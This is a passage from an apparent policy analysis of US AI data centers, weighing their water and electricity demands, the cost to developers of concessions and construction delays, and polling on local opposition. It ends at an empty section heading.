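A site withdraws more water than it consumes, because some of the water drains away instead of evaporating. The table is based on the assumption that 75% of the withdrawn water evaporates. It also uses Han and colleagues' estimates that water demand on the hottest day is 2.5 times the average for cooling towers and 6.5 times the average for dry coolers with evaporative assistance.

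| Cooling system | WUE | Consumed per year | Withdrawn on an average day | Withdrawn on the hottest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.2 | 2.5 billion gallons | 9.2 million gallons | 23 million gallons |
| Dry coolers with evaporative assistance | 0.15 | 320 million gallons | 1.2 million gallons | 7.5 million gallons |
| Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers only | about 0 | almost none | almost none | almost none |

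Evaporative assistance uses almost 90% less water over a year than cooling towers, but only two-thirds less on the hottest day. The estimate of 7.5 million gallons is close to the 8 million reserved for the Indiana campus. Liquid-cooled chips might cut the estimate by about half. In a very hot climate, cooling towers might need twice as much water as the table shows.

### The electricity that replaces the water

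In Nevada, one company runs two data centers that make a useful comparison. The site that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an average PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the one that relies heavily on evaporation. If switching to dry cooling had the same effect on the reference campus, and its computers did the same work, it would need:

8.76 TWh × 6.4% to 10.2% = 0.56 to 0.89 TWh more a year

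That is as much electricity as 54,000 to 86,000 average households use. Generating it with efficient gas plants would add roughly 220,000 to 360,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year.

The difference is greatest in hot weather, when the fans run fast and the chillers switch on. Han and colleagues use a difference in PUE of 0.15 at the summer peak as a reference case. For this campus, that would add 136 MW of demand when the grid may already be close to its limit. If the utility won't deliver more than 1,000 MW, the computers can use only about 800 MW in those hours instead of 909 MW.

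Some companies claim that evaporative cooling saves much more power, 25% to 35% in peak summer conditions. If that applied to the whole campus, the dry-cooled version would need at least 1,330 MW, which seems too high for a modern site, so the claims may refer only to the cooling equipment. Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024), by contrast, calls the yearly increase in energy use from its waterless design "nominal" compared with its evaporative sites. That is plausible for warm liquid loops in a cool climate, but less plausible for Phoenix.

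### A small share of the nation's water

People who think the water problem is exaggerated usually cite national totals. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed 66 billion litres (17.4 billion gallons) of water in 2023, up from 21.2 billion litres in 2014. It put their average water usage effectiveness (WUE) at 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calculates that data centers accounted for less than 1% of US water consumption, even including the water used to generate their electricity.

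Maven's Notebook's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) reports a higher figure from the Congressional Research Service, about 2% for direct use alone. That is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley estimate, which is only about 1% of public water systems' consumption, a total that excludes farms. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), focuses on electricity. It projects that data centers' electricity use will more than triple between 2024 and 2030, so water estimates for 2023 will soon be badly out of date.

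Federal figures that Han and colleagues cite imply that crop irrigation withdraws about 105 billion gallons of water a day, roughly 1,400 times their estimate for data centers in 2024. The next table compares the reference campus's annual water use with that of other users. The farm and golf figures are round assumptions, and the household figure comes from an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) comparison that implies about 82 gallons per person a day.

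| The campus withdraws as much as | With cooling towers | With evaporative assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland irrigated with three feet of water a year | 3,400 acres | 430 acres |
| Golf courses that put four feet a year on 100 acres | 26 | 3 |
| People using water at home | 112,000 | 14,000 |

The International Energy Agency's estimate for an average mix of cooling systems falls between the two columns. The agency estimates that a 100 MW site consumes about as much water as 2,600 households, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. At that rate, a site the size of the reference campus would consume about as much as 26,000 households.

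On these numbers, a campus with evaporative assistance uses a modest amount of water for a farming county or a city with several golf courses. But comparing its total use with that of golf courses can understate its demand on municipal water, because data centers get most of their water from municipal systems, while US golf courses get only 7% to 9% of theirs that way. If the courses in the table got 8% of their water from the town, the campus would draw as much municipal water as 40 of them.

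### A large share of one town's supply

Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, has studied AI's water use for several years and is one of Han's co-authors. They argue in their paper that the main problem is peak demand, which yearly totals don't show. A water utility has to build pumps, pipes and treatment plants big enough for the hottest day. They estimate that most data centers use 3 to 10 times as much water on that day as on an average day, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other users as a group.

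Few towns have that much capacity to spare. In a federal survey from 2006, the latest of its kind, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Even systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people averaged 3.86 million, about half of what the reference campus would need with evaporative assistance. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water." The county expected water rates to rise by 33% over two years to pay for upgrades for industry and other growth, unless it found outside funding.

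Data centers also return a smaller share of the water they withdraw than public water supplies do. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collected figures for 65 sites around the world, mostly run by large technology companies. At the median site that reported both withdrawal and consumption, 74% of the water withdrawn did not return to its source, compared with about 12% for US public water supplies as a whole. The paper also examined an industry claim, based on a Virginia study, that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. The median site in its sample withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, nearly seven times as much as the average large office building. The industry claim and the paper's figure could both be right, because many sites in northern Virginia rely on dry cooling and the paper's sample probably leaves out smaller data centers.

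Data centers can also use little water because supplies are short. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers with about 4,000 MW of computing load withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 20 to 50 million gallons if they had all used evaporative cooling. The utility had less than 30 million to spare. Limiting evaporative cooling has moved some of the strain from the water system to the electricity grid.

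Understanding AI is right that data centers use little water compared with farms and factories, but to judge whether a particular town's system can cope, residents need to know the campus's hottest-day demand and the utility's spare capacity. Residents who object to any use of cooling water may be exaggerating the danger, but a request for 8 million gallons a day from a small system may be a good reason to object.

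Developers can often pay to solve the local problem. Han and colleagues estimate that new water capacity costs $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day, so serving the reference campus with evaporative assistance would cost $75 million to $300 million. Microsoft is paying $25 million for water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia. Tanks filled in cooler weather can also reduce peak demand. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) finds that they work well at a 105 MW site under idealised conditions. Storing enough water for a long heatwave is harder. If the reference campus needed 7.5 million gallons a day for ten days and the town could supply 2 million a day, the campus would have to store 55 million gallons.

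### Microsoft's waterless design

Microsoft announced in December 2024 that all its new data center designs since that August used a system that evaporates no water for cooling. A sealed loop carries heat from the chips, and chillers and fans pass it to the outside air. The company planned to pilot the system in Phoenix and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026 and to start opening the new sites in late 2027.

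By June 2026 the design was running only at the Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft says new AI data centers use as little water*, though Microsoft was building several similar campuses. The sealed loop handles more than 90% of the cooling there. The rest relies mainly on outside air, with extra water in the hottest weather.

Microsoft compares the campus's yearly water use to a restaurant's. That may be accurate but leave out the peak daily demand that the water utility has to plan for. Han and colleagues describe an unnamed AI campus in Wisconsin that fits the same description. It expects to use about 23,000 gallons on an average day, but it asked for 700,000 gallons a day of capacity to cool its non-AI servers in hot weather. It should need cooling water for no more than 480 hours a year.

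The average WUE across all the data centers Microsoft owns was 0.27 in 2025, down from 2.3 in the early 2000s. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's upcoming data centers to use closed loop zero water evaporation design* gave the figure as 0.30 in 2024, so recent progress has been slower. Total water use can still grow if a company adds data centers faster than it improves their efficiency. Han and colleagues cite a large technology company's internal projection that its direct water use could rise by about 75% from its 2024 level despite big gains in efficiency.

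Microsoft also says it replenished more water than it withdrew in its 2025 financial year, through projects such as repairing leaks and restoring wetlands. Such projects can help a river basin, but they help a town's water system on the hottest day only if they add capacity or reduce demand in that system.

### What dry cooling leaves

Dry cooling increases the water used to generate a data center's electricity, because it takes more power to run. Many gas, coal and nuclear plants evaporate water for cooling, while wind turbines and solar panels use very little. The Berkeley estimate of this indirect use in 2023 was 211 billion gallons, or about 1.2 gallons per kWh, which is 12 times the direct figure. At that rate, generating the reference campus's electricity would consume 10.5 billion gallons a year. Replacing its cooling towers with dry coolers would save 2.5 billion gallons on site but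 add 0.7 to 1.1 billion at power plants.

Most water used at power plants isn't drinking water, and the plant may be in another river basin, so a town short of water could still be much better off. For this reason, research described in *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (Salata Institute, Harvard, 2026) treats cooling and electricity as separate water problems. But the water used to generate electricity can also come from dry places. The environmental group Ceres estimates that in seven states with around half the country's data centers, 66% of the electricity generated uses water from areas under medium-high to extremely high water stress, according to the trade publication Facilities Dive.

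ITIF argues that the Berkeley figure may be too high because it leaves out private power supplies and power purchase agreements, which often involve wind and solar. This correction is fair for solar panels that actually supply a campus. But it has the same weakness as the claims about carbon when a company only matches its yearly electricity use with renewable purchases, since the gas plants that supply the data center at night still use water.

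The new designs also do little about existing data centers. Microsoft says about 90% of the fleet it owns uses low- or zero-water cooling, but this includes sites that need a lot of water on hot days. Replacing the equipment at those sites would be expensive, and a dry system might need more power than the site can get. Lawmakers could force some changes. Burns (2026), in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*, reports that a New York bill might affect existing sites with water-intensive cooling.

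Construction uses water too, whatever cooling system the finished site has. Crews need it to mix concrete, control dust and fill the sealed cooling loop, among other things. HotHardware's *Microsoft says new AI hubs slash water use to restaurant levels* reports that Microsoft fills its loop once. For a rural water system with little to spare, construction could be a bigger strain than the normal operation of a dry-cooled campus.

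Finally, dry cooling can make noise worse. Cooling towers also have fans, but dry coolers have to move much more air because they don't use evaporation. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so running a fan 20% faster takes about 73% more power. By a common engineering rule, the faster fan is also about 4 decibels louder. The fans run fastest in hot weather, when neighbours are likely to have their windows open.

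A developer can reduce the noise by installing more coolers and running them more slowly. Twice as many fans at half the speed move the same amount of air with a quarter of the power, and they should be about 12 decibels quieter. They also take up more land and cost more to buy. Sound walls and greater distance from homes help too, but a constant hum can bother people even when within the legal limit.

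## What the concessions cost AI developers in money and time

Offering all the remedies together would cost the reference campus hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with billions for its computers. The campus would pay its full grid charges, buy clean power for every hour, cool without water and make a yearly payment to the town. Delay is a separate and often larger expense, because a campus earns nothing until it has electricity.

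### The package compared with the cost of the campus

Much of the information about what AI companies pay for chips is private, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites two ratios that make an estimate possible. The investment firm New Street Research estimates that a data center's chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the center spends on electricity. Bank of America estimates that this equipment accounts for about 80% of capital spending, and that buildings, cooling and electrical systems make up the rest.

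Assume that the campus pays 8 cents per kWh, replaces its chips every four years and uses its buildings for 12:

- Electricity: 8.76 billion kWh × $0.08 = $0.7 billion a year
- Chips and servers: 7 × $0.7 billion = $4.9 billion a year, or $19.6 billion every four years
- Buildings and other equipment: $4.9 billion (a quarter of $19.6 billion) ÷ 12 = $0.4 billion a year

The total is about $6 billion a year, before staff, maintenance and interest. The campus costs about $24.5 billion to build and equip, though the true figure may be twice as high. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* cites a Bernstein Research estimate that opposition has held up 38,000 MW of projects worth $380 billion. That is only $10 billion per 1,000 MW, so it probably leaves out the chips. If it covers the other 20% of capital spending, the whole campus would cost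 $50 billion. The lower estimate is more cautious here because it makes the concessions look more expensive by comparison.

| Concession | Basis | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid charges | $600 million instead of $467 million, as in the earlier example | $133 million |
| Clean power matched hour by hour | $6 to $27 per MWh | $53–237 million |
| Dry cooling | 0.56 to 0.89 TWh more electricity, at 8 cents per kWh | $45–71 million |
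| Local payment | Assumption | $25 million |
| Total | | $256–466 million |

The annual local payment equals Microsoft's one-time payment for water and sewer improvements in Leesburg, Virginia. The table leaves out some smaller costs. If the developer had to post Virginia's $1.5 billion collateral in cash, and its cost of capital was 6% a year, that would add up to $90 million in costs in the first year. If dry cooling reduced the computers' power by 12% for 500 hot hours, the campus would lose about 0.7% of its yearly computing, worth about $41 million.

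The package therefore adds about 4% to 8% to the yearly cost of the campus. The next table shows what could change that.

| Case | Package per year | Campus cost per year | Package as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | $256 million | $6.0 billion | 4% |
| High estimate | $466 million | $6.0 billion | 8% |
| High estimate, $50 billion campus | $466 million | $11.5 billion | 4% |
| High estimate, chips at half the price | $466 million | $3.6 billion | 13% |
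| All power from a new nuclear plant at $215 per MWh | $1.4 billion | $6.0 billion | 23% |

Every extra $10 per MWh for electricity adds $88 million a year, or about 1.5% of the campus's yearly cost. The whole package would reach 20% of that cost only at $137 per MWh, which is more than the campus pays for electricity without the package. New nuclear power would bring it to that level, but hourly matching with a mix of cheaper sources wouldn't. The package's share also rises if chips become much cheaper or owners keep them for eight years instead of four.

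Whether a developer can afford the package depends on its income. At the rental prices that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a 100 MW site would earn nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A campus ten times that size would earn nearly $24 billion a year, and the high estimate for the package, $466 million a year, would be about 2% of that. But the researchers consider their revenue estimates much less certain than their cost estimates. If a glut of computing power brought rents down close to costs, the package could determine whether the campus made a profit. This would matter most to a specialist developer that has borrowed heavily and has no other business.

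### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center that a large technology company builds on an empty site in each of ten countries. The model adds up income and costs over 12 years, then adds a final value for the business equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It assumes that customers initially pay $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip, that this price falls as newer chips appear, and that customers use 70% of the available hours. Future income is discounted by about 6% a year after inflation. The model averages the case where the site waits for a grid connection with the case where it runs on its own gas generators until the connection is ready.

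The US site is worth about $10 billion in the model. The table shows how much different problems would reduce that value. It also shows the losses for a site the size of the reference campus, assuming they grow in proportion to site size.

| Change | Loss for 100 MW | Loss for 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6-month delay | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1-year delay | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
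| 18-month delay | $877 million | $8.8 billion |
| Electricity costs 50% more | $221 million | $2.2 billion |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million | $4.4 billion |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | $3.4 billion |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million | $1.7 billion |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that how soon a data center can get power matters more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs. They think a company should be willing to pay at least twice the usual US price for electricity if that lets it open the data center a year sooner.

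The one-year figure of $543 million per 100 MW is close to what discounting alone would produce. If a company receives $10 billion one year late and discounts it at 6%, it loses $566 million. So the model seems to include little or no loss from customers who go to a competitor in the meantime, or from research that a company can't do without the computers, though the researchers mention both as reasons why delay matters. The cost of a year's delay is probably higher than the model's figure for a company racing to build the best model. It could be lower for a landlord that hasn't yet bought any chips and expects demand to last.

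The model can also be used to convert the cost of the concessions into months of delay. At 8 cents per kWh, the high estimate of $466 million a year is equivalent to a 66% increase in the campus's electricity bill. In the model, that increase reduces the value of the campus by about $2.9 billion, as much as a five-month delay would. With power at 5 cents, the package is equivalent to a delay of about ten months. A developer should therefore be willing to pay for the whole package if it gets the campus running a year earlier, but has much less reason to pay if opponents delay the project anyway.

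States can also use tax breaks as leverage. Garofalo and Adelson report in *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy* that Ohio, Oregon and Arizona have paused at least some of their tax breaks for new data centers. In the Carnegie model, losing a typical state's incentives costs a developer nearly as much as a six-month delay.

### Concessions that save time and concessions that lose it

Flexible demand is the best bargain for a developer. If the reference campus gave up 0.25% of its computing each year, it would waste about $15 million of its $6 billion yearly cost. Giving up 1% would waste $60 million. If this connected the campus to the grid six months sooner, the developer would gain $3.5 billion. The International Energy Agency estimates that the US and the EU could accommodate about 110,000 MW of new data centers if they could reduce their demand on the grid 1% of the time.

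On-site power can save even more time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged the construction times of 20 large US projects that Epoch AI tracks, including some that were still unfinished. Projects relying mainly on their own power took 13 months to start operating, and those relying on the grid took 25. They thought that Epoch might have picked unusually fast projects and that grid queues had since grown, so they used 18 and 30 months in their model, which kept the gap at 12 months. Starting 12 months sooner would be worth far more to the reference campus than the $1.7 billion it would lose if turbines doubled in price.

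The Carnegie timelines leave out the planning and land permits that come before construction, where many of the delays occur. This may be why they seem to conflict with BloombergNEF's finding that development times haven't improved. Building a gas plant doesn't shorten zoning disputes, and it may give neighbours another reason to object.

Developers also have to wait for gas turbines. Industry analysts told the researchers that large turbines, of about 50 MW or more, take two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. A developer in a hurry would probably have to use smaller turbines or engines, which are available sooner. But it would need a great many of them, and the researchers doubt that on-site gas works well for campuses that need thousands of megawatts. Most operators treat on-site gas as a temporary supply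 until they can connect to the grid.

Some cleaner on-site options, such as fuel cells and solar panels, can also be supplied quickly. Google is building a group of data centers in Minnesota alongside 1,900 MW of wind, solar and batteries. But solar farms need a lot of land, and one developer told the researchers that permits were the biggest obstacle to building them for data centers.

A promise to buy clean power can cause almost no delay or a very expensive one, depending on its wording. In 2024, the typical new US power plant waited 30 months for approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to begin operating. A developer that signs a contract with such a plant can open its campus first and use ordinary grid power in the meantime. A state could instead require the new clean supply to be running before the campus opens. If the developer applied for both on the same day, the campus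 might be ready after 30 months and then wait nearly three more years for the plant. At a 6% discount rate, that wait would cost about $16 billion, several times as much as the whole package of concessions. Climate groups have good reason to want the stricter rule, because it keeps the campus from running on gas for those three years, but it would also give AI-risk advocates a long delay they hadn't asked for.

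Governments can also make concessions profitable for developers by speeding up their projects in return. Pennsylvania promises faster permits, coordinated state support and tax incentives to data center developers that meet its standards. The state House voted 134 to 68 in June to write the standards into law, according to Truth on the Market, but the Senate didn't act, and Governor Shapiro said he would consider using his executive powers. Saving the reference campus even three months would be worth about $1.8 billion to the developer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend similar fast-track programs, but these work only if the government can shorten the wait. A governor who speeds up state permits can't do much about a shortage of transformers, whose delivery in North America takes more than two years on average.

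### What opposition has stopped so far

Developers have to weigh these costs against what happens if they concede nothing. The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. It counted $156 billion worth of projects that opponents stopped or stalled in 2025, according to the Financial Times column *Is AI the new fracking?* (Foroohar, 2026). For the first three months of 2026, it counted at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion. *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that this was the most in any quarter since tracking began in 2023, and that the researchers didn't think it was a temporary spike.

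A later figure raises some doubt about that. *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026) gives a total of $198 billion for the first half of 2026, without naming a source. If Lacalle is using the same series, the second quarter added only about $68 billion, roughly half as much as the first, but he may be using a different count.

Most of the money in these counts probably belongs to projects that are only late, although the Ars Technica headline calls all $130 billion "blocked". In an earlier quarter, the second of 2025, opponents blocked $24.2 billion worth of projects and delayed another $73.7 billion, according to the newsletter *The Human Cost Of Compute*, so about a quarter of the total was blocked. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news site, counts only cancellations and found at least 25 in the US in 2025, many more than in 2024, according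 to Calma and Welle (2026) in The Verge.

Some of the blocked projects would never have opened. McKibben's *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* cites an estimate that utilities receive five to ten connection requests for every data center that developers will build. A developer may apply in four or five places for a single project. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of requests are dropped when utilities ask for money. A project that has reached a public hearing is presumably more serious than an enquiry to a utility, so the share of blocked projects that were speculative is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

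If 25% of the $130 billion in projects from early 2026 was blocked, as in the earlier quarter, that is roughly $32 billion. If half of those projects were never going to be built, and half of the rest moved elsewhere, AI companies lost about $8 billion worth of data centers that quarter. Another $49 billion worth of real projects would open late. Both halves are guesses, and other reasonable guesses could double or halve the result. At that rate, AI companies would lose about $32 billion worth of data centers a year, while America's biggest technology companies plan to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. That comparison slightly overstates the losses relative to annual spending, because developers spread a project's cost over several years.

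### Where blocked projects go

Masley has the impression that big AI companies mostly build elsewhere rather than fight local opposition. After one project met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, the developer moved it just across the state line, according to AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. The institute argues that this is a reason to make a moratorium national, since a developer can respond to a local one by picking a nearby district with weaker rules. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, opposes such restrictions but agrees that if one state doesn't build data centers, another will.

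Moving delays a developer least when it has already applied in several places. If one county refuses, the developer can carry on with the next application and may lose only a few months. A developer planning a campus that needs 1,000 MW has fewer alternative sites and may also lose its place in the queue for electricity, which can easily delay the project by a year.

Moving a project also requires a place that will accept it, and for years the obvious choice was Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical US project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, but they say projects mostly move this fast in places with favourable regulation, such as Texas. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, the developer got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. That changed in August, when Governor Greg Abbott froze grid approvals for data centers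 of 75 MW or more. In September he also halted environmental permits. Lacalle says the Texas pause put almost 20% of planned US capacity at risk of delay.

It's unclear how long Texas will stay closed to new data centers. Lacalle writes that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, has promised to turn the pause into a formal moratorium. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* cites a New York Times report that she and other newly elected AI sceptics want projects to benefit their communities rather than to stop them entirely. If that report is right, a developer that offers good concessions might still be able to build in Texas.

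Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* explains why Texas matters so much. If only a few states had bans, companies could build in the others and AI progress would hardly be affected, but if nearly all states had them, companies would have nowhere in the country to build. The effect of each new ban therefore depends on how many states already have one.

Building abroad can't replace much American construction in the near future. Asterisk reports that capacity in the Middle East may grow from 1,000 MW to 3,300 MW over five years. That increase would be enough for two reference campuses. Asterisk also reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In the longer term, the incentive to leave the US could be strong. In the Carnegie model, the US is the second most attractive of the ten countries,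 after the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would also put it behind Finland, Canada and India.

### Narayanan's estimate of 5 to 10 hours

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who cites the figure, adds that it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. He gives the result without the calculation, but a simple model shows what would have to be true for the estimate to be right.

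Suppose the computing power available to AI companies doubles every year, from 1 unit to 2. If a state would have hosted a share *s* of the new unit, a complete ban leaves the companies with 2 − *s* units at the end of the year. The delay is the time they need to catch up:

delay in years = log₂(2 ÷ (2 − *s*))

AI also improves through better methods, so a shortage of computing power delays it by less than this. The last column assumes that growth in computing power accounts for a third of AI progress.

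| State's share of new capacity | Delay in computing power | Delay in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.5% | 32 hours | 11 hours |
| 2% | 5 days | 42 hours |
| 20% | 55 days | 18 days |

Narayanan's estimate is reasonable for a state with less than half a percent of new AI capacity. For an average state, with 2%, the delay in this model is almost two days. A state with a fifth of the country's planned capacity, as Lacalle's figure suggests for Texas, could delay AI by two or three weeks. These delays depend heavily on the assumption that computing power drives a third of progress. If developing better methods also requires experiments that need many chips, the true delays would be closer to the middle column.

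Other features of the model make it overestimate the delays. A ban on new permits doesn't stop sites already under construction, and some blocked projects would move to other states. If every blocked project moved and lost three months, the delay would be roughly a quarter as long. But bans in several states add up, and they make it harder for projects to move. If states with half of all new capacity imposed bans together and no project could relocate, computing power would fall five months behind, and AI progress nearly two months. Narayanan's figure is good evidence that a single small state can't slow AI much, but it doesn't apply to a movement that wins bans in most of the country.

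### Training sites and sites that serve users

The calculation gives all computing power equal weight, but AI-risk advocates worry most about the training of more capable models. As far as Masley knows, local opposition hasn't blocked any of the dozen or so campuses where those models are trained. He thinks restrictions elsewhere are a bad trade for safety, because they make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, who would have less experience of what it can do while the models kept improving.

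Blocking ordinary data centers could also slow training somewhat, though probably much less than blocking a training campus would. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data center uses new chips for training at first and gradually switches them to serving users. If opposition left a company short of sites for serving users, it could move some of that work to its training campuses, leaving fewer chips for training. Or it could turn customers away and lose revenue that would have helped pay for its next campus.

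Training campuses are also harder to move, because a company can't easily start again in another state halfway through construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a site of more than 1,000 MW takes one to three years to build, and some take longer. Elon Musk's xAI finished Colossus, which needed about 300 MW, in 122 days. Meta expected its Hyperion site, at more than 1,500 MW, to take four to five years.

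Delay also matters more at these sites because the largest ones are growing so fast. If the record size keeps doubling every ten months, it will become 2.3 times as large during a one-year delay. A developer planning a record-breaking campus would therefore have good reason to accept almost any concession that cost only money, and to resist one that required waiting for a power plant.

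## Whether opponents accept the concessions

Residents could still oppose a data center even if its developer paid for every remedy. Nobody can test this properly yet, because hardly any developer has offered them all and most of the promises are too recent for residents to have seen results. But there is some evidence from the reasons opponents have given pollsters, their reactions to hypothetical offers and, in a few places, their responses to real ones.

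### What opponents say is wrong

In March 2026, Gallup (2026) phoned 1,000 American adults and asked whether they would favour or oppose building a data center for AI in their area. Of those surveyed, 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour.

In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel to explain their views in their own words. The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026) puts the sample at 2,054 adults. Half of opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five raised local quality-of-life concerns, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic harm, such as higher bills. Most of the remaining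 answers were about AI itself.

The four remedies cover much of this list, but it isn't always clear which remedy would answer an objection. Someone who says that data centers use too much energy could be thinking of bills, emissions or waste, and a large-load tariff helps only with bills. Gallup's results also suggest that opposition is tied more closely to worry about the environment than to worry about energy supply and prices. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. Among adults who worry about the supply and price of energy, 73% were opposed, compared with 65% of those who don't.

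Objections also differ by party. Pew Research Center found in January that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, while 44% and 33% thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs. Clean power might therefore do more to satisfy Democrats, and a bill guarantee more to satisfy Republicans.

People choose far more complaints when a pollster reads them a list. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a July poll of 2,202 registered voters in which at least 73% were concerned about each effect listed, from higher electricity bills (77%) to industrial noise (73%). Such lists are bad at ranking concerns, because respondents can easily agree with every item. But they give some idea of which complaints would remain if a developer dealt with the biggest one. In the National Security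 Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults, nearly 80% of opponents said they had been influenced by all five factors it asked about: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI.

### Opinion before and after the pledge

Opposition to data centers was growing before technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, and it kept growing afterwards. Four Heatmap polls that used the same wording, described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), found opposition of 42% in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and about 75% in August. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found large increases, but San Angelo LIVE!'s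 *New Polls Show Data Centers Issue is Toxic* (2026) reports almost no change among Texas voters over the summer.

| Poll | Opposed earlier | Opposed later |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, US voters | 42% (August 2025) | about 75% (August 2026) |
| Emerson, US voters | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) |
| Annenberg, US adults | 49% (ending March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Texas voters | 56% (June 2026) | 57% (August 2026) |

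In Virginia, where people have lived with data centers the longest, the share comfortable with new ones in their community also fell, from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to a Washington Post-Schar School poll reported in Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026).

Many voters may never have heard of the pledge, so its apparent failure doesn't show that other concessions will fail too. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning group, found that telling voters about policies like the pledge made them more likely to support AI data centers, according to Heatmap. That would be unlikely if most of them already knew about the pledge and had dismissed it.

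The pledge also hadn't had time to change anyone's bill. Households on the mid-Atlantic grid are still paying capacity prices from earlier auctions. The share of voters in Heatmap's poll who blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices grew from 28% in August 2025 to more than half by May. National polls can't rule out that opposition may have risen even faster without the pledge, because there is no similar country where companies didn't sign it.

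Other voters may like the terms but doubt that companies will keep them. In the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), 61% wanted Congress to make the pledge binding and only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough. A state commission could give these voters the stronger concession they want. The trend in the polls is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the pledge helped.

### Offers that change minds in surveys

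Support for data centers usually jumps when pollsters attach a condition. The Rainey Center told voters that modern data centers reuse their water for up to a decade. Climate Power (2026), a clean-energy advocacy group, compared support for data centers powered by fossil fuels with support for those powered by clean energy. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports how 1,007 likely voters reacted to a local data center with and without AI safety rules.

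| Poll | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rainey Center | Recycled cooling water | Net support up by 31 points |
| Climate Power | Clean power instead of fossil fuels | Net support of +25 instead of −16 |
| AI Policy Institute | AI safety rules instead of none | 38% opposed instead of 57% |

These effects are large enough that, if they lasted, clean power alone could turn majority opposition to data centers into majority support. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for Climate Power, also describes views as very fluid and says voters are receptive to local sites that run on wind and solar.

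Concessions may win less support in practice than they did in these tests. Climate Power wants more clean energy and the AI Policy Institute wants AI regulation, so each tested a condition it was already promoting, and each found that it raised support. Perhaps voters like almost any assurance. A better experiment would include an assurance unrelated to the usual complaints, such as a promise about the building's color, to measure how much of the increase comes from hearing good news of any kind.

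The comparisons also favor the conditions. Someone told that a data center will have no AI-specific rules may become more worried than someone told nothing about rules. At a real public hearing, an opponent would also reply to each claim. They could easily challenge the recycled-water message, because it omits any water that evaporates outside the building. Voters who say yes to a data center "powered by clean energy" may not have in mind one that still runs on gas at night.

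### What it would cost to pay residents

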